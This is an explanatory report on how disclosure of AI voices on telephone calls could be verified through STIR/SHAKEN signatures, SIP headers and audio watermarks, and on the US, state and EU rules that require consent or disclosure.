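# Verifying AI Disclosure on Live Telephone Calls: Caller Authentication, Audio Watermarks and Signed Credentials

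## What would it mean to verify that a caller has disclosed an AI voice?

An AI voice agent is software that talks with people on telephone calls in a generated voice. A business can use one to book appointments or answer a support line, and a criminal can use the same technology to imitate someone the victim trusts. Some laws and proposals require disclosure, which means telling the called person that AI generates the voice they hear. The notice can be spoken, shown on the phone's screen, or encoded in a mark that only a machine can read.

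An authority that enforces such a rule has to find out whether the caller gave the notice on a particular call. A recording would settle most cases. The technical proposals are meant to work without one: signed caller numbers, signed statements about who is calling, watermarks hidden in the speech, and software that recognises synthetic speech by its sound. Each addresses only part of the question, which is easiest to see by following one call from end to end.

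### One call, from the agent to the handset

When a clinic's AI voice agent calls a patient about an appointment, the call begins as a request from the clinic's software to a speech service. OpenAI, whose GPT-Live service places calls of this kind, asks the developer for six connection settings: the number to call, the address of a phone company that accepts internet calls, the type of login, a username, a password, and the caller number to send. None of the six records that the voice is artificial. The developer also picks a voice in the same request, but that choice configures the conversation and is not among the settings for the phone company. So the speech service, the one system certain to have the information that the voice is synthetic, has no listed field for passing it on.

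The speech service and the phone company then set up the call with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), a family of messages that start, manage and end calls on internet-based phone networks. The opening message, the INVITE, has a "From" field in which the sender identifies the caller. As Peterson, Jennings and colleagues (2018) point out in *Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)*, the recipient cannot check that field without cryptography, so callers can spoof it by showing a number they have no right to use. OpenAI accordingly warns developers to treat the SIP headers of incoming calls as untrusted.

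The voice travels separately from these messages, as a stream of audio, and OpenAI's instructions for incoming calls list different network addresses for the two. A phone call therefore has two channels, one for set-up and one for sound, and a mark placed in one is absent from the other.

The call next goes to the originating provider, the company that puts it on the public network. In the United States, this provider must sign the caller number under STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards against spoofing. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), sets out the steps. The provider builds a small token called a PASSporT and puts it in the "Identity" header of the INVITE, along with the location of the key needed to check it. The basic token, as Peterson and colleagues define it, holds the calling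 number, the called number and the time of signing. The US version adds an attestation level, a grade for how well the provider knows its customer and the customer's right to the number. The FCC describes this information as encrypted, which is a little misleading, because the standard prescribes a signature over encoded text that every company handling the token can read.

Intermediate providers now carry the call towards the patient. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of six providers to show how the token can be lost on the way. One route from the first provider to the sixth uses SIP on every link, and the token arrives if every provider on the route supports it. On the other route, the third provider hands the call to a company that still runs an older switched network, known as TDM (time-division multiplexing).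 Such non-IP networks set up calls with different signalling, which has no place for a PASSporT. When the third provider converts the call, it passes on the numbers and the audio without the token.

The clinic doesn't control the route its calls take. Providers usually choose the next link based on price, reliability or internal policy, and Adei and colleagues note that routes change often. An agent might call the same patient on Monday and Thursday with the same signature, and the signature might arrive on only one of the calls.

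An all-internet route can lose the token as well, because a telephone gateway commonly ends the incoming session and starts a new one so that the provider can apply its own routing and billing. According to Adei and colleagues, this frequently strips out the STIR/SHAKEN headers. The industry has a workaround, approved as a standard in July 2021 and still in early deployment. The provider about to convert the call leaves a copy of the token in a shared database, and the provider at the far end looks it up by the two phone numbers. Adei and colleagues object that the databases copy each record to one another nationwide, in readable form, so companies with no part in the call can learn who called whom. If the token also carried a statement about AI, the databases would hold that too.

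The terminating provider comes last and delivers the call to the handset. It fetches the key, checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call. The patient may see none of this. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the attestation levels as opaque to users.

The audio travels more easily in one respect, since every network on the route carries it, including the non-IP ones, but it does not arrive unchanged. A codec, which compresses speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end, discards some of the sound. OpenAI's outbound service sends audio in a codec called Opus, while ordinary telephone lines use narrowband speech at 8,000 samples a second, so some company along the route may have to convert one into the other. Noise and uneven timing degrade the audio further. The patient can still understand the words, but a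 faint signal hidden in the audio may no longer be detectable.

### Signatures, certificates and watermarks

A digital signature is a short value that a signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the value against the message, and the check fails if even one digit of a phone number in the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that whoever holds the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

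A certificate ties a public key to a named party. A trusted body issues and signs it, much as a passport office vouches for the name beside a photograph. According to the FCC, 11 approved certification authorities issue certificates to phone companies in the US system. Without the certificate, a valid signature on the clinic's call would prove only that somebody had a key.

An audio watermark is a pattern of small changes to the sound that listeners should not notice but a matching detector can find. CallShield, a system built by Rabhi and colleagues, hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of live speech, or 25 bits a second. The bits can mean whatever the sender and receiver agree on. CallShield uses them to prove that the caller holds a secret key which the two parties exchanged beforehand, so that a customer can recognise her bank. It does not flag AI, so a bank's AI voice agent with the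 right key would pass exactly as a human clerk would. Anyone reading a proposal for a watermark should therefore always check what the mark is meant to indicate.

The signature on the set-up messages can also tie the encrypted audio channel to the call. When the two ends encrypt the audio by one particular method, Peterson and colleagues have the signer include a fingerprint of the audio key, so that a thief who copies the header cannot take part in the conversation. They add that establishing who placed a call has little purpose without comparable assurance about the audio that follows. But the signature is equally valid whether a human or a machine speaks through the channel.

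### Four questions about the same call

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating four questions as one: who has the right to the number, who is answerable for the call, whether the voice is synthetic, and whether anyone told the person being called that it is.

STIR/SHAKEN is designed to verify the calling number, and its result has no bearing on the voice. Nassar (2026) stresses this in *Robocalls* by distinguishing caller ID spoofing, where the displayed number is false, from voice spoofing, where AI clones a voice the victim trusts. A fraudulent call may involve both, either, or neither. The clinic's agent has a synthetic voice and a genuine number.

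It is harder to establish who is answerable for a call, because several companies may stand between the person whose interests the call serves and the provider that signs it. The clinic hires a software firm, the software firm buys minutes from a reseller, and the reseller buys them from a company with its own network. The FCC acknowledges that a signing provider often knows only the reseller. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, gave the FCC a very similar example, in which a firm that makes practice-management software for medical offices adds automated appointment reminders. The firm probably does not think of itself as a phone company, and Numeracle could not tell whether the signing rules apply to it. The FCC has proposed new definitions to settle such cases, including "initiating provider" for a company that serves the caller directly but has no network of its own.

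An investigator can usually find a provider to ask about a call. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that a US provider may accept calls directly from another provider only if that provider has a filing in the database, which holds more than 11,000 filings. The originating provider must also know its customers and take steps to keep illegal calls off its network. These duties help an investigator work back towards a responsible party, but they don't establish what kind of voice was on the line.

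The US call authentication rules deliberately do not address whether a voice is artificial. The FCC's 2026 notice on call authentication mentions the separate rules on artificial and prerecorded voices once, and calls them "not relevant to the discussion here," which is reasonable in a document about phone numbers. But it means nobody should take a verified number as a sign that a human is calling, or a failed check as a sign that a machine is.

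Whether anyone told the called person that the voice was AI is a separate question. A detector could establish that a voice is synthetic without showing whether the caller disclosed it. A call could also carry a valid machine-readable mark that the called person's phone never displays. Whether such a mark counts as disclosure depends on the wording of the rule.

### Where a disclosure can sit

The caller can put the disclosure in the spoken words, in the set-up messages or in the audio signal.

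A spoken disclosure, such as "This is an automated assistant calling for the clinic," needs no new equipment. It works over any codec and network that can carry a conversation, and the called person hears it directly. However, they have to answer the call before they can hear it, and no evidence of the disclosure remains afterward unless somebody recorded the call.

A statement in the call's set-up messages could reach the phone before it rings, and a provider could sign it. Of the three places for the statement, only this one lets a person use it to decide whether to pick up. However, the statement is lost if the call crosses a non-IP network.

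An audio watermark is part of the sound, so it can cross a non-IP network if it survives the codec. It is absent until the agent speaks, and it is useless to a person whose phone has no detector.

### Three kinds of caller

How well any of this works depends heavily on who is calling. The clinic wants to comply. A second caller, such as a firm selling home insurance, uses a real number and company name but would rather not disclose its AI voice because it suspects that people hang up on machines. A third is a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to impersonate the patient's bank.

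| | Clinic | Sales firm | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right to the number shown | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| An investigator can find who is answerable | Yes | Yes | With difficulty |
| The voice is synthetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The caller tells the called person | Yes | No | No |

The clinic can mark its call correctly and still have the mark lost as the call crosses the network, and it may then suffer for the loss. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), an earlier notice in the same proceeding, reports that missing STIR/SHAKEN information leads providers further along the call path to label or block calls improperly. A rule that treated unmarked AI calls as violations would expose the clinic to the same kind of mistake.

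The sales firm is the real target of a disclosure rule, and it matches the clinic in every row but the last. Authenticating its number doesn't help verify disclosure, since the number is genuine, but it does provide a name and address if someone complains.

The third caller is already breaking the law by committing fraud, so they have no reason to obey a disclosure rule. Rabhi and colleagues assume an attacker who falsifies the caller number, feeds recorded or synthetic speech into the call, and replays sound from an earlier genuine call, hoping its watermark will still be accepted. Designers can make replay harder. Peterson and colleagues, for instance, recommend that the receiving side reject a signed header whose date is more than sixty seconds old. But defences against forged marks don't stop a caller from sending no mark at all.

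### Present marks and missing marks

If a valid mark arrives, someone with a recognised key declared that an AI was speaking, and few people have a reason to declare that falsely. If no mark arrives, the caller may be a human, an AI whose operator didn't declare it, or an AI whose operator did declare it but whose mark was lost at a gateway, on a non-IP link or in a codec. The receiving phone cannot distinguish between these cases.

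Suppose AI voice agents make 20 of every 100 calls. Half of those 20 calls start with a mark, and the network loses four of the ten marks, so six calls arrive marked. Of the 94 that arrive unmarked, 14 come from AI. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that the caller is AI only from 20% to about 15%, which is weak evidence that the caller is human. In general, if AI makes a share *a* of all calls and a share *m* of AI calls arrive with their marks, the share of AI among unmarked calls is *a*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *am*), assuming that no human call carries the mark.

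By the same formula, if 19 of the 20 AI calls arrived with their marks, only one unmarked call in 81 would come from an AI. Peterson and colleagues saw the same difficulty with signed caller numbers. They suggested that a receiver might remember which sources usually sign and distrust them when they stop, or consult a directory of callers who ought to sign. They concluded that receivers could always expect a signature only once some such mechanism became mandatory throughout SIP. Even then, they warned against deciding how to handle a call solely by whether the header is present. This caution matters more for AI voices, because the callers who still send no mark when nearly everyone else does are likely to include the fraudsters.

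## Which rules require disclosure on calls, and what proof do they ask for?

No U.S. federal rule yet requires callers to disclose that a voice on the line is AI-generated. Federal law does require them to get consent for such calls and to identify themselves. A few states and the European Union also require disclosure of the AI itself. Almost none of these rules require technical proof that the disclosure was made.

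### What US federal law already requires

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", but Congress defined neither term. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice and urging them to skip the state's primary. The law firm Cooley reports in *FCC* (2024) that the FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated the calls and soon afterwards ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the TCPA.

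The FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), treats a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking the words. A caller who uses one therefore needs the called person's prior express consent, unless the call is for an emergency or is exempt. If the call advertises something, the consent must be in writing. The caller must also name the responsible business or person at the start of the message, and a telemarketing call must offer a way to opt out of further calls. Perkins Coie's *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI-Generated Content in Calls and Texts* adds that the caller must give a telephone number during or after the message. The FCC may relax this last requirement, since Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that in October 2025 the agency proposed amending the phone-number rule for prerecorded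 calls.

The ruling applies existing restrictions to AI voices and does not prohibit all of them, as an article on JD Supra points out, so the FCC's headline, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates it. The ruling also doesn't require anyone to disclose the AI. If a patient has agreed to automated calls from her clinic, the clinic's AI voice agent can open with the clinic's name, talk for five minutes in a convincing human voice, and comply with federal law without mentioning that it is software.

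Sources disagree on whether these duties depend on how the caller dials. The Congressional Research Service, in its briefing *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), tells lawmakers that a scam call in a cloned voice would not legally be a robocall unless the scammer also used an autodialer, meaning equipment that generates numbers and dials them. The FCC instead treats an autodialer and an artificial voice as alternatives, both in its ruling and in a September draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). On the FCC's reading, which seems the better one given the wording of the statute, one hand-dialled call in a cloned voice is enough to trigger the duties.

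Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, and a court can triple that amount if the caller knowingly broke the law. The FCC and state attorneys general can also act, although collecting fines from robocallers has proved difficult. In these cases, callers defend themselves with a record of consent. The rules do not require a signal, log or recording to show what kind of voice was used.

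### The FCC's 2024 proposal

In August 2024 the FCC proposed a disclosure duty in a notice with almost the same title as the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The notice would define an "AI-generated call" as one in which a tool generates a voice or text with "computational technology or other machine learning", processes natural language to do so, and communicates with a called person "over an outbound telephone call". It lists large language models and predictive algorithms as examples. The wording is so broad that "computational technology" could describe a text-to-speech program from the 1990s. The FCC asked whether the definition was too broad or too narrow, and whether it needed one at all, since the TCPA already covers artificial voices.

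The proposal covers only outbound calls, which excludes a large class of conversations. If the patient phones the clinic and the same AI voice agent answers, the clinic does not have to give her notice. The FCC explained that the TCPA covers only calls that a caller makes or initiates, and that it did not want to burden the customer-service systems companies already use to answer the phone.

On outbound calls, the caller would have to mention AI twice. When asking for consent, it would have to disclose clearly that it intends to use AI-generated content. Then, at the start of the call, it would have to give its name and "disclose whether the call uses an artificial intelligence-generated voice". The word "whether" is odd because the FCC's explanation mentions only telling people that a call does use AI. But the draft rule is in a paragraph that governs every artificial or prerecorded message,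 so read literally, it would require a school that plays a recording of its head teacher to announce that the voice is not AI. This may be loose drafting, but the literal reading would make enforcement easier. Leaving the statement out at the start of any automated message would be a breach, so an investigator with a recording would not need to work out how the caller had made the voice.

The FCC asked whether the notice should include "a special tone, icon, badging, or other indication", and which would be most cost-effective. None of these appears in the draft rule. In a separate inquiry attached to the proposal, it only sought public comment on software that monitors calls and flags AI voices used without the required notice. It recognised that such software raises a privacy problem because it has to analyse what people say, and that asking for the caller's permission could let malicious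 callers block the analysis.

People with speech or hearing disabilities would be exempt when they use technology to speak for them, as long as the call contains no advertising. They would not have to prove their disability. The FCC thought requiring proof would be burdensome and intrusive. It saw no reason so far to expect abuse, but it asked whether scammers might exploit the exemption.

More than two years later, this still appears to be only a proposal. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the 2024 ruling as the FCC's regulation of AI-generated robocalls and a pending House bill as the measure that would require disclosure. The FCC's September 2026 draft order revises the TCPA rules, mainly on how people withdraw consent, but its summary of the changes includes no requirement to disclose AI use.

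### Consumer groups that want a narrower duty

The National Consumer Law Center and three other consumer and privacy groups argue in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024) that many calls don't need an AI disclosure. Their examples are a message with the time of a medical appointment and a call that reads out a login code. In these calls, a human administrator has fixed the words in advance, the voice doesn't pretend to be anyone in particular, and the listener loses nothing if software reads the words out. The groups consider ordinary consent to an artificial or prerecorded voice sufficient for such calls.

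They support both of the FCC's proposed notices for two other kinds of call: interactive calls, in which the AI asks and answers questions, and calls that clone a particular person's voice or falsely claim to come from a particular business or government body. Their worry about interactive calls is clearest in debt collection. A debtor who believes she is talking to a human may answer questions about what she can afford, while the software uses her answers to press for payment. The system may also make false statements, which she has less reason to doubt if she doesn't know she is talking to an AI.

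This distinction matches the risk of deception more closely than the FCC's does, but it is harder to check from outside. The clinic's one-way reminder and its conversational agent could use the same voice, so a detector or mark that showed only that the voice was synthetic would not establish a breach. An investigator would also need to know whether the software could respond. Network-wide AI monitoring of calls could reveal this, but the groups restate their "vehement opposition" to it.

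### The petition on political calls

The most recent dispute is over the existing consent requirement for AI calls. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to allow noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without prior consent. The FCC sought comment on the petition in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), with replies due on October 19, about two weeks before the midterm elections.

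The Club for Growth argues that the current rules are outdated and restrict political speech. According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press story, it also expects AI voices to help groups reach voters in more languages and to make polls more accurate by reaching more people. It offers a limit of three calls in any 30 days and an end to the calls within 10 days of a request to stop. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* for the National Consumer Law Center, replies that the cap means little when every campaign, committee and non-profit has its own allowance. Ten days is also a long time near the end of a campaign.

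Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that a waiver so close to the vote would open "a huge opportunity for abuse". Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three sitting commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that unwanted political calls to mobile phones are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls, and that nobody has a workable definition of a political call.

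The FCC could have ruled in late October. EPIC was still treating the petition as undecided on October 30, four days before the election.

The petition asks the FCC to waive the consent rule, so callers would presumably still have to identify themselves. But that rule is currently the only part of federal law that gives people a say about artificial voices. If the FCC removed it for political calls without adopting the 2024 proposal, an AI could call a voter without her consent and without having to disclose that it is an AI.

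### Bills, state laws and the EU

Two bills before the House deal with AI calls. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 1027, the QUIET Act, would require disclosure on robocalls that use AI "to emulate a human being". It would also double the maximum penalties for certain violations in which the caller uses AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. H.R. 334 would extend older technical standards to systems that send AI-generated messages. Those standards require the message to give the caller's number or address, and the system to free the line within five seconds of being notified that the person has hung up. Neither bill had received a hearing by May 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

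State law is less uniform and in places stricter. The National Consumer Law Center cites Utah's 2024 AI law, which requires businesses in covered transactions to give the notice aloud at the start of a spoken exchange. Since Utah narrowed the duty in 2025, businesses generally have to disclose AI use only if the customer clearly asks, but members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive data and personal advice. A clinic's scheduling agent would probably have to disclose that it is AI only if a patient asks whether it is human.

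California's law on automatic dialling devices already required a live person to introduce a recorded message. Under an amendment that took effect in 2025, that person must also say if the message uses an artificial voice. The statute was written for recorded messages, and how it applies to software that converses is less clear. Maine's 2025 law fits AI voice agents better because it covers software that simulates human conversation in text or sound. It requires a clear notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe they are dealing with a person. Unlike the FCC's proposal, the Maine and Utah laws apply regardless of who placed the call.

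Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from August 2, 2026, requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious. Providers whose systems generate synthetic audio must also mark the output in a machine-readable form, though systems already on the market get extra time to comply with this requirement. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, such as a clone of a real person's voice, must disclose that the content is artificial.

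The marking duty is the only rule here that requires a technical measure. It applies to the company that makes the voice generator, not the clinic or sales firm that places the call. The mark has to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves open whether it must survive a telephone codec. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking, from December 2025, called for providers to combine information attached to a file with a watermark inside the content, because no single technique was good enough. A live phone call delivers no file to the listener, so marking would have to rely mainly on the watermark.

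| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Penalty | Technical proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA, as the FCC reads it | Caller | Outbound call in an artificial voice: consent and caller's name, no AI notice | $500 a call in a private suit, up to $1,500 if knowing; FCC fines | None |
| FCC proposal (not in force) | Caller | Outbound AI-generated call | As under the TCPA | None; the FCC asked about a tone or icon |
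| H.R. 1027 (not in force) | Caller | Robocall in which AI emulates a human | Higher maximums for harmful impersonation | None described |
| Utah | Business or licensed professional | A clear question from the customer, or a high-risk interaction | Up to $2,500 a violation | None |
| California | User of an automatic dialling device | Recorded message in an artificial voice | Up to $500 a violation | None |
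| Maine | Business | Consumer could mistake the software for a person | Remedies for unfair trade practices | None |
| EU, notice of interaction | Provider of the AI system | System interacts directly with people | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None |
| EU, marking | Provider of the generator | System generates synthetic audio | Same | Machine-readable mark |

### Where the definitions strain

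The most awkward case is voice conversion, in which software changes a human agent's voice in real time, perhaps to soften an accent or imitate someone else. The FCC calls AI voices artificial mainly because no person is speaking, but here a person speaks every word. The ruling also relies on an earlier FCC decision that the law still covers soundboard calls, in which a live agent presses buttons to play recorded clips. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), a law-firm analysis, accordingly reads the restrictions as covering a live agent who controls an artificial voice so that someone else seems to be speaking.

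That reading probably covers a human who talks through a clone of a relative's voice, which is the kind of deception the FCC describes. It fits accent softening less well, because nobody pretends to be another person. The 2024 definition doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires a tool that processes natural language, and a converter might only reshape sound. Under the EU Act, the notice of interaction seems not to apply because the called person is talking to a human, but the duties on synthetic audio and deepfakes might. A detector could correctly report a synthetic voice in all these situations without settling which rules apply.

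Relay services let people with hearing or speech disabilities hold phone conversations through an intermediary. If a human operator reads the caller's typed words aloud, the voice is human. If software reads them, the voice is artificial under the FCC's reasoning, even though a person chose each word. Taken literally, that reasoning would require someone who speaks through such software to get a friend's consent before calling the friend's mobile. The FCC has proposed an exemption to remove this requirement. The National Consumer Law Center would prefer to exclude these voices from the definition of "artificial voice". The FCC also sought comment on that option and asked how to keep telemarketers from using it as a loophole. Under either approach, some lawful calls would have a synthetic voice and no notice. Because users need not prove a disability, nothing on the line would distinguish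 these calls from violations.

A human from the sales firm might open a call and pass it to an AI voice agent two minutes later. The FCC's explanation places the notice at the beginning of the call, when "you are speaking to an AI" would be false. The draft rule places it at the beginning of the message, which could mean the handover. The EU's test is the first interaction with the AI system, which makes more sense here. A disclosure in the call's set-up messages would also come too early, whereas a watermark would start with the synthetic voice.

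### What honesty costs the caller

*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, *Marketing Science*, 2019) reports an experiment in which a financial-services company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. The chatbot was disclosed as a machine at the start of some calls, later in others, and never in the rest. Without disclosure, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

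The drop was smaller when the company disclosed later in the call and among customers who had used AI before. Rules that require disclosure at the beginning therefore require it when it costs the seller most. The smaller drop among customers who had used AI suggests that the loss may have shrunk since 2019, as people have become used to talking with AI, but the experiment can't show by how much. It also tested only one company's tightly scripted calls.

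In a newer study, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel examined about 70,000 job applicants, whom a recruitment company assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Of those who could choose, 78% took the AI, and the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than the human ones. Applicants knew when they were talking to an AI. The study does not measure the effect of disclosure, because no group spoke to an undisclosed AI, and applicants have good reason to stay on the line. But it suggests that the clinic, whose patients want their appointments, has much less to lose from disclosure than a company making sales calls.

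A rough calculation shows how strong the sales firm's temptation not to disclose could be. If *s* is the share of undisclosed calls that end in a sale, *v* the profit on a sale and *d* the share of sales that disclosure destroys, disclosure costs the firm *dsv* per call. If the penalty for an undisclosed call is *F*, the firm makes more money by not disclosing whenever the chance of a penalty is below *dsv*/*F*. With five sales per 100 undisclosed calls, a profit of $200 each, the 80% loss from 2019 and a penalty of $500, disclosure costs $8 a call and the threshold is 1.6%, or 16 penalties per 1,000 undisclosed calls. Complaints alone may not lead to that many, because people who never realise that they spoke to an AI have no reason to complain.

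## What does a STIR/SHAKEN signature prove?

To penalise the sales firm for hiding its AI voice, an authority has to find out who placed the call, and a STIR/SHAKEN signature can help. A valid signature proves that a particular phone company signed the call and made a graded claim about the caller's right to use the number, but it proves nothing about the voice.

### Signing a call and checking the signature

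When the clinic's call request arrives, the originating provider works out which customer sent it and whether that customer may use the number. It then builds the PASSporT, a short text in two parts. The header holds what the receiving end needs to check the signature, and the payload holds the details of the call. The token below uses invented values for the clinic's call and follows the layout for the US version in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information* (Wendt and Barnes, 2026).

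| Part | Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | alg | ES256 | Signature method |
| Header | typ | passport | The text is a PASSporT |
| Header | ppt | shaken | US version, with the extra fields "attest" and "origid" |
| Header | x5u | (a web address) | Where to fetch the signer's certificate |
| Payload | attest | A | Attestation level |
| Payload | dest | 12025550178 | Called number: the patient |
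| Payload | iat | 1796137200 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970: 3 p.m. UTC on December 1, 2026 |
| Payload | orig | 12025550143 | Calling number: the clinic |
| Payload | origid | 7d1f0c2a-5b7e-4c39-9a10-2f6e8b43d5c1 | Provider's own code for where the call started |

None of these nine fields describes the voice. Extensions such as Rich Call Data can add information, but the basic token has no field to show that the caller is software. The draft by Wendt and Barnes would replace the 2019 standard without adding one.

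The provider signs the header and payload with its private key and puts the result in the Identity header of the INVITE. The provider may hire a contractor to run the signing software. The FCC allows this if the provider chooses the attestation level itself and signs with its own certificate, so the provider remains responsible for the claim.

The terminating provider fetches the certificate from the address in the token, confirms that an approved certification authority issued it and that it hasn't been revoked, and uses its public key to check the signature. The provider also compares the two phone numbers and the time in the token with the SIP message that carried it. As Wendt and Barnes explain, this comparison leaves out the attestation level and the origin code, which only pass information from the signer to the reader. The signature protects the attestation level from tampering in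 transit, but the terminating provider can't tell from the token whether a call marked A deserved that level.

In October 2025 the FCC asked whether providers that bring foreign calls into the United States could use the origin code to mark where those calls came from. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), which publishes the SHAKEN standards, opposed the idea in its January 2026 *Comments* because the code has meaning only for the provider that created it. Wendt and Barnes recommend a new code for every call, so that outsiders cannot work out which callers share a gateway. ATIS's objection would also apply to an AI flag in this field.

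### What A, B and C mean

ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier*, a technical report from 2020, quotes the SHAKEN standard's conditions for each attestation level. The signing provider must meet every condition marked "Yes" for the level it gives. A dash means the level's definition does not mention the condition.

| Condition | A (full) | B (partial) | C (gateway) |
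|---|---|---|---|
| The provider is responsible for putting the call on the internet-based phone network | Yes | Yes | – |
| It has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify the customer | Yes | Yes | – |
| It has established a verified association with the number used for the call | Yes | No | – |
| It has no relationship with whoever started the call | – | – | Yes |

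A B attestation means the provider knows its customer but has not confirmed the customer's right to the number. It does not indicate spoofing. A typical C attestation is for a call from abroad, signed by the gateway provider that received it from a foreign company.

The rules conflict on when an originating provider may give a call a C. According to the FCC, the standard also permits a C when a provider cannot meet the conditions for an A or a B. But guidance from the industry board that governs the system lists a C from an originating provider as an example of an improper attestation. A provider that gives a C because it has failed to identify its own customer could therefore follow the standard and still breach the guidance.

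"Verified association" is the loosest of the terms. The governing board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), publishes its rules in STI-GA's *Policy Decision Binder* (2026), which lists four ways to establish the association:

- The provider assigned the number to the customer.
- The number belongs to a range assigned to a business or wholesale customer.
- The provider has ascertained that the customer may use the number, for instance from a business agreement.
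- Customers share the number, but the provider can track which of them used it for certain calls or at certain times.

The standard lets each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, on the theory that a careless provider will lose its reputation. The FCC believes some providers have defined that right too broadly.

### Who may sign, and who can stop them

Anyone can generate a key and sign a token, so the system depends on who can get a certificate. Under ATIS's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2026), the Governance Authority makes the rules, the Policy Administrator applies them, and certification authorities issue the certificates. In the United States, the Governance Authority is a board of 12 people from the phone industry, including staff of AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and Google. The Policy Administrator is a company called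 iconectiv.

To get a certificate, a provider first asks the Policy Administrator for a service provider code token, a signed voucher showing that the provider holds a particular company code. The token is separate from the PASSporT and is not sent with calls. The provider submits it to any approved certification authority, which checks the Policy Administrator's signature and issues a certificate for that one code. For a website certificate, the applicant usually proves control of a domain name instead. Phone certificates expire, and the provider needs a valid token to get the next one.

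The certificate identifies the phone company, not the caller. The clinic's phone number is the only thing in the token or the certificate that identifies the clinic.

To get a service provider code token under STI-GA's rules, a phone company generally needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company number, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database certifying that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or follows the robocall mitigation rules. The FCC objects that none of these requirements tests whether the applicant is a legitimate business, and has proposed making STI-GA vet applicants and existing token holders more closely.

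A provider can lose its token if it fails to pay its fees, breaks the SHAKEN specifications (for example, by giving an A to a call that doesn't qualify), or issues a delegate certificate that its holder persistently misuses. It can also lose its token over falsified information in a recognised PASSporT extension, which would matter if an extension ever carried a statement about AI. A court or the FCC can also order revocation for violations of federal law on caller ID authentication.

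Most disputed cases start with a complaint from another company in the system. STI-GA doesn't accept complaints from consumers, who have to go to their phone company or a regulator. If the board takes up a complaint, the accused provider normally has 10 days to respond, and revocation requires a two-thirds vote. After a revocation, the certification authorities cancel the provider's certificates, and it can no longer sign calls. The provider can appeal within five business days or apply for reinstatement with a plan to fix the problem. If reinstated, it spends six months on probation.

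The process is quicker when the FCC orders a provider's removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database. The provider has five business days to show that it has refiled or asked the FCC for permission to do so. Otherwise it normally loses its token on the tenth business day.

The board told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. Some providers accused of improper attestations corrected them in time to keep their tokens, while others lost their tokens and got them back after making corrections. The FCC thinks the board may be too forgiving and its complaints procedure may be too formal.

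Even a stricter board would not enforce AI disclosure. STI-GA warns on its complaint form that the content of calls "will not be a determining factor" in revocation decisions. If a provider correctly gives the sales firm an A attestation, the board has no reason to act against the provider, even if the firm's AI passed for a human.

### What the signing provider may not know

The FCC describes two "knowledge gaps", situations in which an originating provider lacks the information it needs for a reliable attestation. Both are likely to affect AI voice agents, because companies often add an agent to their existing phone arrangements.

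A provider may be unable to confirm a customer's right to use a number that came from another company. Suppose the clinic has had the same number from its local phone company for 20 years. Its new AI voice agent calls through a different provider but shows the old number so that patients recognise it. The clinic has every right to do this, but the new provider did not assign the number and has no record of its own linking the number to the clinic. Unless the provider finds other evidence, it should give the call a B attestation.

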